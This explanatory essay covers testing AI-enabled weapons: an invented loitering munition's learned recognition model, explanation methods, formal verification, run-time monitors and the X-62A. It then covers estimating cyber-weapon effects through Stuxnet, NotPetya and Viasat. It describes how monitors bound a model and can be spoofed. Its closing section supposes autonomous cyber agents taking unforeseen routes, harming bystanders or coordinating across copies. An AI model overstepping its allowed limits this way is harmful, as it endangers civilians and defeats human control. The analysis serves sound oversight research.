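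The Department of Defense suggested in 2025 that programmes might invite bids with different levels of data sharing. A programme office could then compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing needed without it. This works only while several suppliers are competing, so testers have to say early what they need. For the invented munition, they would want the labelled training pictures, the model file for every version, and the developer's own flight records, including the failures. They would also want to keep the recording equipment, which engineers often remove at delivery, because every retraining changes a model's performance, usually by an amount that nobody can predict.

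### Decision models

Porter and colleagues propose that testers build a "decision model", a simplified account of which features of the surroundings drive a system's choices. It has to predict the weapon's behaviour accurately enough for the purpose at hand, but it doesn't have to reproduce every number in the network. If people wrote the rules, testers can take the decision model from the design. If the software learned from examples, testers vary the inputs systematically and record how the outputs change.

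An expert then considers whether this way of deciding could work everywhere the system has to operate. If a self-driving car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, the expert can tell without a long trial that it will fail on gravel. If the decision model passes this check, the testers use it to predict behaviour in new situations. They compare the predictions with what happens, first in simulation and then in live trials, and revise the model when a prediction fails.

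Trials are most useful when rival models of how the weapon decides predict different behaviour. Suppose the testers think there is a 95% chance that the invented munition responds to the shape of a vehicle and a 5% chance that it responds to mud. Both explanations predict that it will leave trucks alone in a dry desert, so the 299 clean encounters don't change these odds. The testers then park a tractor in mud. A munition that responds to shape might dive on it 2% of the time, and one that responds to mud 80% of the time. A dive is therefore 40 times as likely under the mud explanation, and a single one raises the odds of that explanation from 1:19 to about 2:1, or from a probability of 5% to 68%.

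The calculation covers only the explanations that the testers thought of. The munition might be responding to the colour brown, which would also fit the results. Testers also need a great deal of realistic data, and recorded film isn't always enough. A drone that can't identify an object may fly round it for a better view, which a recording can't provide.

Testers can find some faults without knowing the correct answer for each input. For such cases, the Department of Defense recommends "metamorphic testing", in which testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, replacing the mud under a vehicle with sand should not change the vehicle's label. If the label changes, the testers have found a fault, even if they never identified the vehicle.

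Developers can also make the software easier to model by dividing it into stages. In an example from Porter and colleagues, one module turns pixels into edges, and later modules turn the edges into corners, the corners into shapes and the shapes into objects. Each module may be opaque, but testers know what should go in and come out. They test each module alone, and then in longer chains because small errors add up. If four modules are each right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about 92% of the time.

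### Explanation methods and faithfulness

Explanation methods are meant to show what influenced a single answer. A saliency map highlights the pixels where a slight change would most affect the model's score. Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many altered copies of a picture, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which parts of the picture mattered most.

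Suppose the invented munition gives a picture of a tank in mud a score of 0.92 for "armoured vehicle". Covering the turret lowers the score to 0.88, and covering the tracks lowers it to 0.85. Replacing the mud with dry sand lowers it to 0.31. The model therefore seems to depend mainly on the mud, at least in this picture.

Example-based methods retrieve the training pictures that the model treats as most similar to a new picture. For a tractor in a wet field, the method might return five pictures of tanks in mud. A tester might notice the mud, but might equally conclude that the munition was matching large vehicles and working properly.

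An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what the model used. A saliency map that highlights a tank's turret is plausible because a soldier would look there too, but the model may be relying on mud in the image. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it can lead a tester, and later an operator, to stop looking for the real cause.

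Testers can check by experiment whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Changing the highlighted feature should change the model's answer, while changing something else should have little effect. Testers can also replace the model's learned numbers with random ones. If the map still outlines the turret, it reflects the edges in the picture rather than anything the model learned.

Even a map that passes these checks can mislead, because it shows where the model is sensitive but not why. If it highlights the area around a tank's tracks, the model may be responding to the tracks or to the mud around them. Covering part of a picture with a grey rectangle also creates an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the rectangle itself. The result also applies only to that picture and others close to it.

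Some researchers are designing systems that display reasons for their outputs. The munition might show "tracks and turret visible" beside its label. Haugh and colleagues call this approach promising but note that somebody still has to look inside the system to check whether the stated reasons are true.

Developers could instead use a simpler model that people can follow from the start. According to Brookings, more complex algorithms tend to be more accurate but harder to explain, so developers have to choose which matters more. Porter and colleagues find that systems built entirely from readable rules typically perform worse than learned ones. But some of a complex model's advantage may come from shortcuts such as the mud, and that part would disappear on different ground. Before accepting the trade-off for a weapon, testers should compare both kinds of model on ground that neither was trained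 on.

Recent authors are cautious about how much explanation can achieve. The Department of Defense wrote in 2025 that theoretical understanding of learned models was limited and had not yet produced practical tools for determining where a model performs well. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, expects some opacity to remain because AI systems adapt to their surroundings with incomplete knowledge. The Department of Defense's narrower point applies to a munition whose model stays fixed after launch, but Wood's applies less clearly because it depends partly on a definition of AI that includes such adaptation.

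### Formal verification

Testing samples a program's behaviour, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove that the program has a stated property in every case. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weapon that must not fire while its turret is rotating. Suppose the program contains this rule:

fire = trigger pressed AND NOT turret rotating

The trigger and the turret have four combinations of states, and the rule allows fire in only one, when someone presses the trigger while the turret is still. A verification tool also checks that no other line in the program can give the order to fire. If none can, the program orders fire only in that one case, whatever values its other conditions take. The proof covers a trillion combinations without anyone testing them individually.

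However, this proof covers only the program. If the turret's sensor sticks, or reports movement a tenth of a second late, the gun may still fire while the turret is turning. Haugh and colleagues add that the methods work only on software up to a certain size and can't establish every property that users want, and that any change to the software may invalidate the proof.

Engineers can prove some properties of learned models too. For example, a tiny model might label a picture a tank if 3a − 2b is greater than zero, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. For a picture with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the score is 1.2. If the brightness of each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. This is above zero, so no change within that limit can alter the label. If each pixel can change by up to 0.3, the lowest score is −0.3, so the label can change.

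Verification tools must calculate such limits through all the layers of a real network, which has many. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Tools have improved since then, but vision models can have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results.

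A larger problem is that this kind of proof shows only that a label is stable, and the label may still be wrong. If the munition labels a picture of a tractor as a tank, the proof guarantees that it will keep labelling it as a tank.

To prove that the software recognises tanks, somebody would have to define, in pixel values, exactly which pictures show a tank. The definition would have to include tanks under nets and tanks half hidden behind barns, and exclude tractors, wrecks and inflatable decoys. Nobody can write such a definition, which is why the developers trained the software on examples, and anyone who could write it would already have a tank recogniser. Porter and colleagues similarly object that if software were good enough to be trusted to check training labels automatically, developers could use it instead of the model they were training.

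Engineers can still prove useful properties of the ordinary code around the model that don't depend on knowing what a tank looks like. They might prove that the munition never arms within 500 metres of its launcher, or never dives unless the model has given the same label to ten successive pictures.

### Run-time monitors and the X-62A

The Department of Defense describes a way for a run-time monitor to override a learned model. The system contains the learned model, a simpler and more dependable alternative, and a module that decides which of the two to use. In the invented munition, the monitor might check position, height and time, and the alternative might be a short program that turns the munition back or ends the flight.

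The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres a second and the monitor checks its position every half second, so it could travel 25 metres between checks. If the measured position may be wrong by 10 metres and the munition needs 150 metres to turn, the monitor must start the turn at least 185 metres inside the boundary. Planners need to know that margin when there are villages at the edge of the area.

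With a working monitor, testers can claim that the munition will stay within its area and time limit whatever its recognition model does. This holds only if the munition's position readings are correct and its controls work. An enemy who sends it a false satellite signal may shift the whole boundary. Haugh and colleagues also warn of attacks designed to trigger the fail-safe, which would let an enemy turn munitions back without shooting at them. The fallback must also be safe. An aircraft can level off and wait for instructions, but a munition two seconds from impact may have no good alternative.

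The munition can still attack a tractor inside the fence; the monitor only reduces the number of opportunities to do so. If the munition meets 30 non-targets an hour and wrongly attacks in 1% of encounters, a one-hour flight will produce 0.3 wrong attacks on average. Limiting the flight to twenty minutes reduces this to 0.1.

The X-62A, an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force modified for experiments, shows how such limits let engineers fly software they don't fully understand. According to Génération-NT's *X-62 VISTA*, engineers can test algorithms more boldly on it than on an ordinary drone because it has an in-flight "safety sandbox" and a human pilot on board who can take control instantly. AI software flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours in December 2022. In 2023, it flew close-range combat exercises against an F-16 with a human pilot, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced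 research agency. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet.

The software did more in later flights. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes trials in which AI agents practised evading simulated missiles while pilots stood by to take over. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents used data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent, supervised by a person, was flying another F-16, one of a group that the Air Force had converted from its ordinary fleet.

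In another series of tests in April 2026, the Air Force tried out improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The same series put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft. Limits that don't depend on the agent are especially useful in this case because the Air Force can enforce them without access to the supplier's code.

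The 27 intercepts are weak evidence of how reliable the agents are. Even if none failed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. They are even weaker evidence about the safety rules, because judging those requires knowing how often the rules had to intervene and whether they worked. Unlike the invented munition, the X-62A also has a pilot who can notice a problem that no rule covers.

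### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Position and height are easy to measure, but a weapon also needs some way to hold off when its recognition model is likely to be wrong. The model's own confidence score might help, but only on ground where it is well calibrated. Suppose the testers sort 400 of the invented munition's answers by confidence on dry desert ground, and then do the same on wet farmland:

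| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right in the desert | Right on wet farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 120 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 |

In the desert, the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. On wet farmland, answers with 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 29 percentage points. Developers can adjust the scores to fit a new set of labelled pictures, but the adjustment holds only for conditions like those in the pictures.

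A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If half the pictures show tanks, a model that gives every picture a 50% chance of showing a tank is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the pictures with tanks from those without.

Calibration can also fail when the mixture of objects changes, even if the model scores each object as before. Suppose the munition gives its top score to 90% of armoured vehicles and 1% of other vehicles. On a range with equal numbers of each, about 99% of the top scores are correct. In a valley with 99 other vehicles for every armoured one, about 99 other vehicles get the top score for every 90 armoured vehicles that do, so fewer than half of the top scores are correct.

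Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. Developers record the model's internal numbers for its training pictures. During flight, the software compares each new picture with this record and holds off if the difference is too large. The developers must choose that limit. If the detector rejects 5% of familiar objects, a munition that sees 60 familiar objects an hour will wrongly hold off about three times an hour. A looser limit will let more unfamiliar objects through.

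Such a detector can have the same blind spots as the model. The invented munition's training pictures were full of mud, so the detector might raise an alarm in the desert, where the munition does not attack trucks, and accept a muddy tractor as familiar. The Department of Defense suggests that a monitor could also check whether tiny changes to the input change the model's label. This would catch some unstable labels, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently.

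### Methods that explain and methods that bound

Haugh and colleagues list four reasons for wanting an explanation: to find the cause of a fault, to predict behaviour, to learn the limits of dependable performance, and to help people trust a system appropriately. They expect each purpose to need a different kind of explanation. Formal verification and run-time monitors can set limits without explaining the learned model, and confidence scores and detectors can only show when to distrust it.

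| Method | Explains or bounds | A question it can help answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access and logs | Explains | Which stage of the software caused this dive? | What will the weapon do on new ground? |
| Decision model | Explains | What will the weapon probably do in a new place? | Does a feature that nobody considered also matter? |
| Saliency maps, LIME and similar examples | Explain one answer at a time | Which parts of this picture affected the label? | Does the same hold for other pictures? |
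| Formal verification | Bounds | Can the program ever give a forbidden order? | Is this object a tank? |
| Run-time monitor | Bounds | Where and for how long can the weapon fly? | What will it attack inside those limits? |
| Confidence scores and unfamiliar-input detection | Bound | Should the weapon hold off from this object? | Why did the model choose this label? |

A legal reviewer needs both test results and evidence from the explanation methods to judge whether the hypothetical munition can tell tractors from tanks. A geographic limit does not show whether it can, however well the limit works. If the testers discover the problem with mud, they can use a limit to reduce the danger, for example by keeping the munition away from farmland after rain. Otherwise, the monitor will still keep the munition away from the villages but will not protect a farmer working inside the permitted area.

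## Estimating what a cyber weapon will do

The testers of the invented loitering munition had the weapon but could not tell why its software acted as it did. People planning a cyber operation, by contrast, can usually read their weapon's code and run it thousands of times, because their own side wrote it. They cannot do the same with the computer the weapon will attack, because that belongs to the enemy.

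*Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the U.S. National Research Council, compares cyberattacks with attacks by bombs and shells. Cyberattacks usually need more intelligence about the target and leave planners with more uncertainty. They also work less directly. For example, a commander attacks the computer that controls an enemy radar in order to shut down the radar, so the intended effect is at least one step removed from the computer attacked.

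Suppose the force that owns the invented munition wants to disable an air-defence radar for thirty minutes while the munition flies past. Its planners have a cyber weapon, also invented, that can shut down the computer controlling the radar's power supply. They have to estimate whether this will disable the radar, for how long, and who else it will affect.

### Reconnaissance

Planners need to know which processor and operating system the target computer uses, down to the exact version and the record of security updates. They also need to know its settings, the equipment attached to it, and the people who run it. Without this information, the National Academies warn, planners can launch only a blunt attack on many machines at once, much as Allied bombers in the Second World War attacked a whole country's infrastructure. There is no objective measure of whether the information is good enough,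 so a commander has to judge that without a figure for how much risk each gap adds.

The information also goes out of date much faster than, for example, the location of a bridge. An administrator can close an unused connection with a few keystrokes, and installing an update can remove a flaw in seconds. The attacker gets no notice of either change. A defender who expects an attack may also change the settings to make the attacker's information worthless.

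Each further check of the radar's computer makes the planners surer of what is on it, but also slightly raises the chance that the victim will notice and change the system. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains in a summary of his research for Lawfare that access to a target has to stay hidden at least until the effect occurs, because a victim who discovers it can cancel the stolen passwords, repair the flaw and remove the software.

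### Ten assumptions at 95%

The planners of the invented operation rely on ten assumptions about the target:

1. The computer runs the software version they think it does.
2. Nobody has repaired the flaw they depend on.
3. The settings are unchanged.
4. The computer will be connected on the night.
5. It really does control the radar's power.
6. No backup computer will take over.
7. No spare generator will start.
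8. The operators will need at least half an hour to restore power.
9. The power supply serves nothing but the radar.
10. No other network depends on the same computer.

If planners rely on ten independent assumptions and are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95% sure that all ten hold, the planners would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

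The single figure of 60% also combines two kinds of error. If any of the first eight assumptions is wrong, the operation will probably fail. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 34%. If either of the last two is wrong, the weapon may work perfectly but cut off someone the planners didn't intend to affect. The chance of an error there is almost 10%. A commander needs both numbers, because he might accept a one-in-three risk of failure but refuse a one-in-ten risk of blacking out a clinic.

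Delay makes the estimate less reliable. Suppose each of the ten assumptions, if true today, has a 2% chance of becoming false in any month. After six months the planners should be only about 84% sure of each, and the chance that all ten hold has fallen from 60% to about 18%.

So far the assumptions have been independent, but real ones seldom are. Several may come from one source, such as a network diagram that an agent copied last spring. Say there is a 90% chance that the diagram is current and a 10% chance that it is out of date. If it is current, each assumption has a 99% chance of being true; if it is out of date, each has only a 59% chance. Each assumption still has a 95% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now 0.9 × 0.99^10 + 0.1 × 0.59^10, or about 81%.

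That looks like good news, but the errors now come in groups:

| How the errors are related | Chance that all ten hold | Chance that four or more are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 0.1% |
| One shared diagram, possibly out of date | 81% | 6% |
| All wrong together or none | 95% | 5% |
| Never more than one wrong at a time | 50% | 0% |

Planners can prepare for one wrong assumption, for example by having a second way to cut the power, but they can do much less about four at once. When the assumptions share a source, finding one false also makes the others more doubtful. If the planners check one assumption and find it false, the chance that the diagram is out of date rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that the other nine assumptions all hold falls to about 17%. If the assumptions were independent, the chance that the other nine all hold would have stayed at 63%.

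Another correlation, between the weapon's success and harm to bystanders, is easier to miss. A careless administrator who leaves old flaws unrepaired helps the attacker, but may also have connected a clinic to the same computer without recording it. The weapon would then be most likely to hurt bystanders on the targets where it works best, and the planners' 10% would be too low for the cases in which it succeeds.

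### A replica of the target

Planners gather what they can about the target, then build a copy and attack it. Such tests are easier to repeat with software than with munitions. Engineers can restore a copied computer to its starting state in minutes and try again, whereas each test of the loitering munition needs a range with vehicles, weather and daylight.

A useful copy of the target is hard to build. The National Academies explain that engineers may need to test a weapon against several versions of an operating system, different settings of the same version, and even different operators. To see whether damage spreads, they have to connect several computers. If the planners of the invented operation can't rule out five versions, four groups of settings and three ways in which the night shift might react, they need 60 replicas to cover every combination. A replica may also need real machinery.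 In a test that became public in 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory used a cyberattack to make a generator destroy itself. A simulated generator could not have given the same proof that physical damage was possible.

Suppose the invented weapon succeeds in all 300 trials. By the rule of 3/n, the planners can put its failure rate on the replica below about 1%. But there is still only a 66% chance that the real target matches the replica in the eight ways that matter for success. A further 3,000 trials would lower the 1% bound without changing the 66%. The munition's testers had the same difficulty with their desert, but these planners also had to build their test environment from their own guesses.

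### The direct effect

When an air force plans to bomb a bunker, it compares the power of the explosive and the usual miss distance with the thickness of the concrete. The physics is well understood, and engineers have checked the calculations on test ranges. The National Academies find no comparable method for cyber weapons. Even the smallest change in a system's setup can completely change how it behaves, and its human operator may act unexpectedly.

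The weapon's own code can also behave in ways its author did not intend. The Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It would have spread even faster without a mistake in the code that chose its next targets. Such a mistake would matter to a commander who had already launched aircraft that depended on the weapon, even if a criminal or vandal might not care about it.

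The estimate also includes how long the effect will last. Many direct effects are easy to reverse. A flood of traffic ends when the attacker stops sending it, and an administrator with good backups can reload a damaged system in minutes. This is useful if a planner wants the radar returned to civilian use after the war, but it is a problem if the radar must stay off for a week, because the defenders will study the first attack and close the path it used.

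Downstream effects are often permanent. If a radar's generator overheats because its controller has failed, the operator can restore the controller but will have to replace the generator.

The National Academies call it far overstated to conclude from all this, as some analysts do, that nobody can predict what a cyberattack will do. Studies made after some large outbreaks have found that whoever launched them could have predicted the number of vulnerable machines fairly well. The public was surprised that these included certain machines, such as those of a hospital or a power company. The individual victims were not predictable, and they matter both legally and to the commander.

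### Spread and indirect effects

An artillery planner can draw a circle around the point of impact and check who is inside it, but physical distance doesn't limit how far damage can spread through a computer network. In an example from the National Academies, damage to a computer at the NATO Defense College in Italy could reach a U.S. Air Force laboratory in New York, and whether it did might depend on the setting of a single switch.

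Planners therefore map a chain of effects instead of drawing a circle around the target. For example, the weapon stops a computer, which stops a generator, so the radar loses power and the munition flies past while the air-defence crew tries to repair it. The longer the chain, the less certain the final effect. Some links are human decisions, which a replica can't reproduce. Others can break for trivial reasons, such as a backup computer missing from intelligence reports, or a cable that a technician disconnected that day because the maintenance schedule had changed the week before.

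A chain of effects can also branch in ways the planners did not foresee. If a hospital takes power from the same plant as the radar, patients may die even though the operation worked exactly as intended. Such branches are common because armed forces and civilians share so much equipment and so many networks, and an enemy may mix military and civilian systems on purpose. A program that copies itself without limits may also spread back to the sender's own systems and harm them.

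Partial damage can be worse than complete destruction. Other systems may cope well when a computer stops responding, since engineers expect connections to fail. If the damaged computer keeps running and sends out late or false data, those systems may act on it. A planner who chooses an option because it destroys less may therefore cause more harm elsewhere.

Research gives planners limited help in estimating collateral damage. Larsson (2025), in *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations*, searched five databases and found 74 relevant papers. Their definitions of collateral damage vary widely, and few researchers have challenged one another's definitions. Most of the legal work deals with military operations in war, although those account for a small fraction of the harm. Larsson suggests that national cyber doctrines should require an estimate of collateral damage, and that researchers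 should use newly available open data to learn which kinds of tool have caused the most. Both suggestions are sensible, but the requirement would achieve little without the research, because planners would still not know how to make the estimate.

Lack of experience is another source of error. When American scientists predicted the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they counted only those the blast would cause. They knew the bomb would kill in other ways but did not know how to estimate those deaths, and the real tolls were far higher.

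### Assessment afterwards

A damaged computer looks like an undamaged one, whereas a photograph can show that a bridge has been bombed. From far away, it can be very hard to tell a successful cyber attack from a failed one that the defenders have disguised as a success. If the radar goes silent on the night of the hypothetical operation, the weapon may have worked, or the operators may have noticed it in time and switched the radar off themselves, ready to turn it back on when the munition is overhead.

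The planners began with a 66% chance of success. Suppose the radar will appear silent 95% of the time if the weapon worked, and 30% of the time if it failed, because alert defenders are pretending it is disabled. After observing silence, the planners should raise their estimate to 0.627/(0.627 + 0.102), or about 86%. That leaves about a one-in-seven chance that the radar is fully able to shoot.

Some effects are easier to confirm, such as a citywide blackout, which anyone there can report. Attackers may also arrange to receive reports from inside the target network, though the defenders may find and falsify them. The National Academies called the 2009 methods for assessing a cyberattack's effects primitive compared with those for physical attacks, and thought the uncertainty might stop commanders from relying on cyberattacks alone for important missions. In the invented example, the munition's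 route should probably not depend on that one radar being disabled.

Poor assessment after an operation also slows learning. An artillery unit that misses can see where the shell fell and correct its aim, but a cyber unit that never learns whether or why an operation failed will carry the same wrong assumptions into the next one.

### Designing a weapon with limited effects

Since planners can't list every connection in advance, they may prefer a weapon that does little harm when their list is wrong. In 2017 Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, three American specialists in computer security and policy, argued against the common belief that cyber weapons are inherently indiscriminate. For a weapon to count as discriminate, they required that an attacker be able to direct it at chosen targets and that it then cause as little significant harm as possible to anyone else.

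They tested the idea on four cases: the floods of traffic against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, Stuxnet, and North Korea's attack on the film company Sony. None did significant damage beyond its target, though for different reasons. A flood of traffic goes where its sender directs it and does not copy itself. In the Sony attack, people rather than software made most of the decisions, after months inside the company's network. Stuxnet had to work without human help, so its developers wrote it to stay harmless unless the equipment around it matched a detailed description of Natanz.

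All these limits depend on intelligence, because a weapon can recognise its target only if somebody has supplied an accurate description. If the description is wrong, a weapon that needs a close match before it acts will usually do nothing, and a commander can plan for that harmless failure. In the invented operation, some wrong assumptions that would otherwise be dangerous would only stop the weapon from working.

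Checking that a cyber weapon has reached the right machine does not prevent harm that spreads through that machine. A check of a radar's computer, for example, would not reveal that a hospital shares its power supply. Bellovin, Landau and Lin considered whether states might label protected computers electronically, as they mark ambulances with a red cross. But an enemy could put the label on military machines, and a weapon that looks for the label might give itself away. The three also worried that a cyber weapon, unlike a bomb, which destroys itself, may leave its code behind for others to study and reuse. One remedy is to tell potential victims about the flaw it exploited once the operation is over, but planners who want to use the flaw again have a reason not to.

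In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2016) complained that the draft's definition of a cyber weapon covered tools for spying as well as tools for damage, which confused its argument about copying. The objection matters less for the two conditions, which concern damage. The choice of cases is a larger weakness. Four attacks that stayed within bounds show that limits are possible, but they are little evidence of how often planners will take the trouble to limit an attack.

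### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), gives a reason to expect that cyber operations will often fall short of what the attacker wants. He compares them with the work of undercover spies, since both secretly enter someone else's system and turn it against its owner. The effectiveness of such an operation depends on its speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the operation produces its effect after it starts. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control is how far the attacker commands the system and the effects that follow. Increasing one of the three tends to reduce the other two.

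The invented operation shows why. If the commander starts it a month earlier, the planners lose the weeks they would have spent finding out who else uses the power supply. If he wants every radar in the country off at once, they must either study dozens of computers instead of one or accept a weapon that treats them all alike. They can keep tight control by going slowly and aiming at a single machine, but the effect may be too small and come too late to be worth the effort.

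Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts the trade-off but thinks it is more general and less decisive than Maschmeyer claims. American bomber commanders over Germany had to balance the same three things, and so did the man who hacked into Citibank in 1994 to steal $10 million. Finding the trade-off in cyber operations therefore doesn't show that they are a form of subversion. Healey also counts secrecy as a fourth quality that attackers can trade away. For example, Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 mail servers gained speed and scale by making little effort to hide.

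In his strongest example, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through a single American software supplier, SolarWinds, and then exploited more than a hundred of them. An attacker who chooses a hundred victims from 18,000 seems to have both scale and considerable control. However, the operation was slow and aimed at spying, which requires less control over side effects than causing damage does.

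In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that cyber operations become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. An article in War on the Rocks explains part of the evidence differently. It argues that U.S. Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help in hours because the command inherited its habits from an intelligence agency that valued patience. If so, some of the slowness that seems inherent in cyber conflict results from how the force is organised, and a different force might be faster without losing control.

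The disagreement is mostly about whether cyber operations are strategically worth having. For estimating an effect, the trilemma works well as a warning, but it can't be used to calculate a number, because "tends to" allows exceptions and control has no unit of measurement. Still, when somebody shortens the schedule or adds targets, planners should assume that their old estimate of the side effects no longer holds.

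### Stuxnet, NotPetya and Viasat

Stuxnet is the best evidence that a cyber weapon's effects can be controlled. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, most of them in Iran. The only known physical damage was at Natanz, where the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its developers predicted the direct effect extremely well, but this took years of work and several versions, and the effect was narrow.

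Stuxnet's developers had much less control over where it spread. It turned up in Indonesia, India and the United States, and accounts differ on whether that spread led to its discovery. Bellovin, Landau and Lin count Stuxnet as a targeted weapon because it did no damage elsewhere, whereas Larsson writes that its indiscriminate spread had a considerable civilian impact. The two views differ because they concern different kinds of harm. No other plant lost its machinery, but thousands of owners had to find Stuxnet on their computers and remove it. An estimate that covers only damage omits this cleanup.

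**NotPetya had almost nothing to limit its spread.** In June 2017 the program struck companies and public bodies in Ukraine and made the data on their computers unrecoverable. Within hours it spread to multinational firms with Ukrainian offices and to some companies in Russia. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, and the Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at up to $300 million.

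In terms of the trilemma, the attackers gained speed and intensity but gave up control. Anyone who checked which foreign companies had networks in Ukraine could have predicted some of the spread, so the case doesn't show that prediction was impossible. We also can't tell from the damage whether the planners misjudged the spread or knew it was likely and didn't mind.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on the American satellite company Viasat disabled modems on a network that Ukrainian forces used. Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon temporarily lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, though the turbines kept producing electricity automatically.

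The Viasat attack affected those turbines, which no map of the battlefield would have included, because their operators bought the same service as the Ukrainian army. A planner could have learned this from a list of customers. The CyberPeace Institute's *Expert Meeting Harms Methodology* (2023) uses Viasat as one of two case studies as it attempts to measure the harm that cyberattacks do to people and societies. Concepts of harm differ between the insurance industry, criminal law and the law of war.

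| Attack | Intended effect | Effect elsewhere | What the attackers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | About 100,000 computers infected, no known physical damage outside Natanz | Speed and scale |
| NotPetya | Ukrainian companies and public bodies disabled | Most of more than 10 billion dollars in damage worldwide | Control |
| Viasat | Communications in Ukraine disrupted | Tens of thousands of customers, and 5,800 turbines without remote control | Control over who lost service |

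Healey notes that Maschmeyer's own research rated NotPetya and the Viasat attack as the most successful of the Russian operations. Both reached many victims through one opening, and both harmed large numbers of bystanders. An attack's success is therefore not evidence that the attacker estimated its side effects well, and a force bound by the law of war could not simply copy the methods that worked. Three famous cases are also a poor sample, because operations that failed quietly or hit only their target seldom become famous.

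### AI agents that choose their own steps

In every case so far, people had decided in advance what the software would do. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) describes Stuxnet as arguably the first highly autonomous weapon because it acted without outside instructions once it was in Natanz. But its developers had written each step and could have described them all to a commander. An AI agent is a program built around a learned model. It receives a goal, chooses a step, checks the result and chooses the next, so its user may not know the steps until the agent has taken them.

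Armed forces are interested in agents because of their speed. Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which machines found and repaired flaws within seconds, a job that usually took people months, while also looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. However, an agent makes a weapon's effects harder to estimate, because its behaviour is opaque, like the loitering munition's, and the target is also uncertain. If an agent has only five options at each of ten steps, there are almost 10 million possible routes to the goal, and a test on a replica shows only the routes the agent took in that test. The real target will differ slightly from the replica, so the agent may take another route. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, delegates at United Nations talks have noted that autonomous features could make information technology much less predictable.

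An agent could reduce uncertainty about whether the attack will succeed. It might notice that the radar has a backup computer and adapt, where a fixed program would fail. Some of the planners' eight assumptions about success would then matter less, but the two about bystanders would matter more, because an agent looking for another way to cut the power could find one that also cuts the hospital's supply.

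Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, describes flaws that make an agent's choices hard to foresee. The agent's reasoning can be brittle, so that a small change in its input changes its behavior arbitrarily. Skewed data can bias its decisions, and it may weigh so many variables that nobody can explain the result. Brittleness most undermines estimates based on tests in a replica of the target network. If the real network differs from the replica in one detail, a fixed program may stop, but a brittle agent may do something it never did in any trial.

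If an agent strikes back at attackers by itself, nobody has time to estimate the effect on the particular target. Vignard recounts an allegation by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, that a U.S. National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind was developing into such a system. Snowden warned that an error could accidentally start a war. The National Academies point out that attackers can take over computers whose owners have no part in the conflict, so a counterstrike at the apparent source might hit a bystander.

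The combined effect of several attack programs is harder to predict than the effect of one. The National Academies note that programs on different computers can coordinate without a central controller, and that programs from different organisations may work against each other on the same target. One might jam a channel that another is secretly using. Planners in the invented operation may not know that an ally has a program on the radar's computer.

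Errors can also be correlated when a force releases many copies of one agent. Suppose it releases 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of attacking something out of bounds. Planners should expect about 10 such attacks if the copies are isolated. But if the copies can communicate, one agent's action may influence hundreds of others, and an estimate based on isolated agents no longer applies. The force would need to test the copies together, and test any barrier between them as carefully as it tests the agents.

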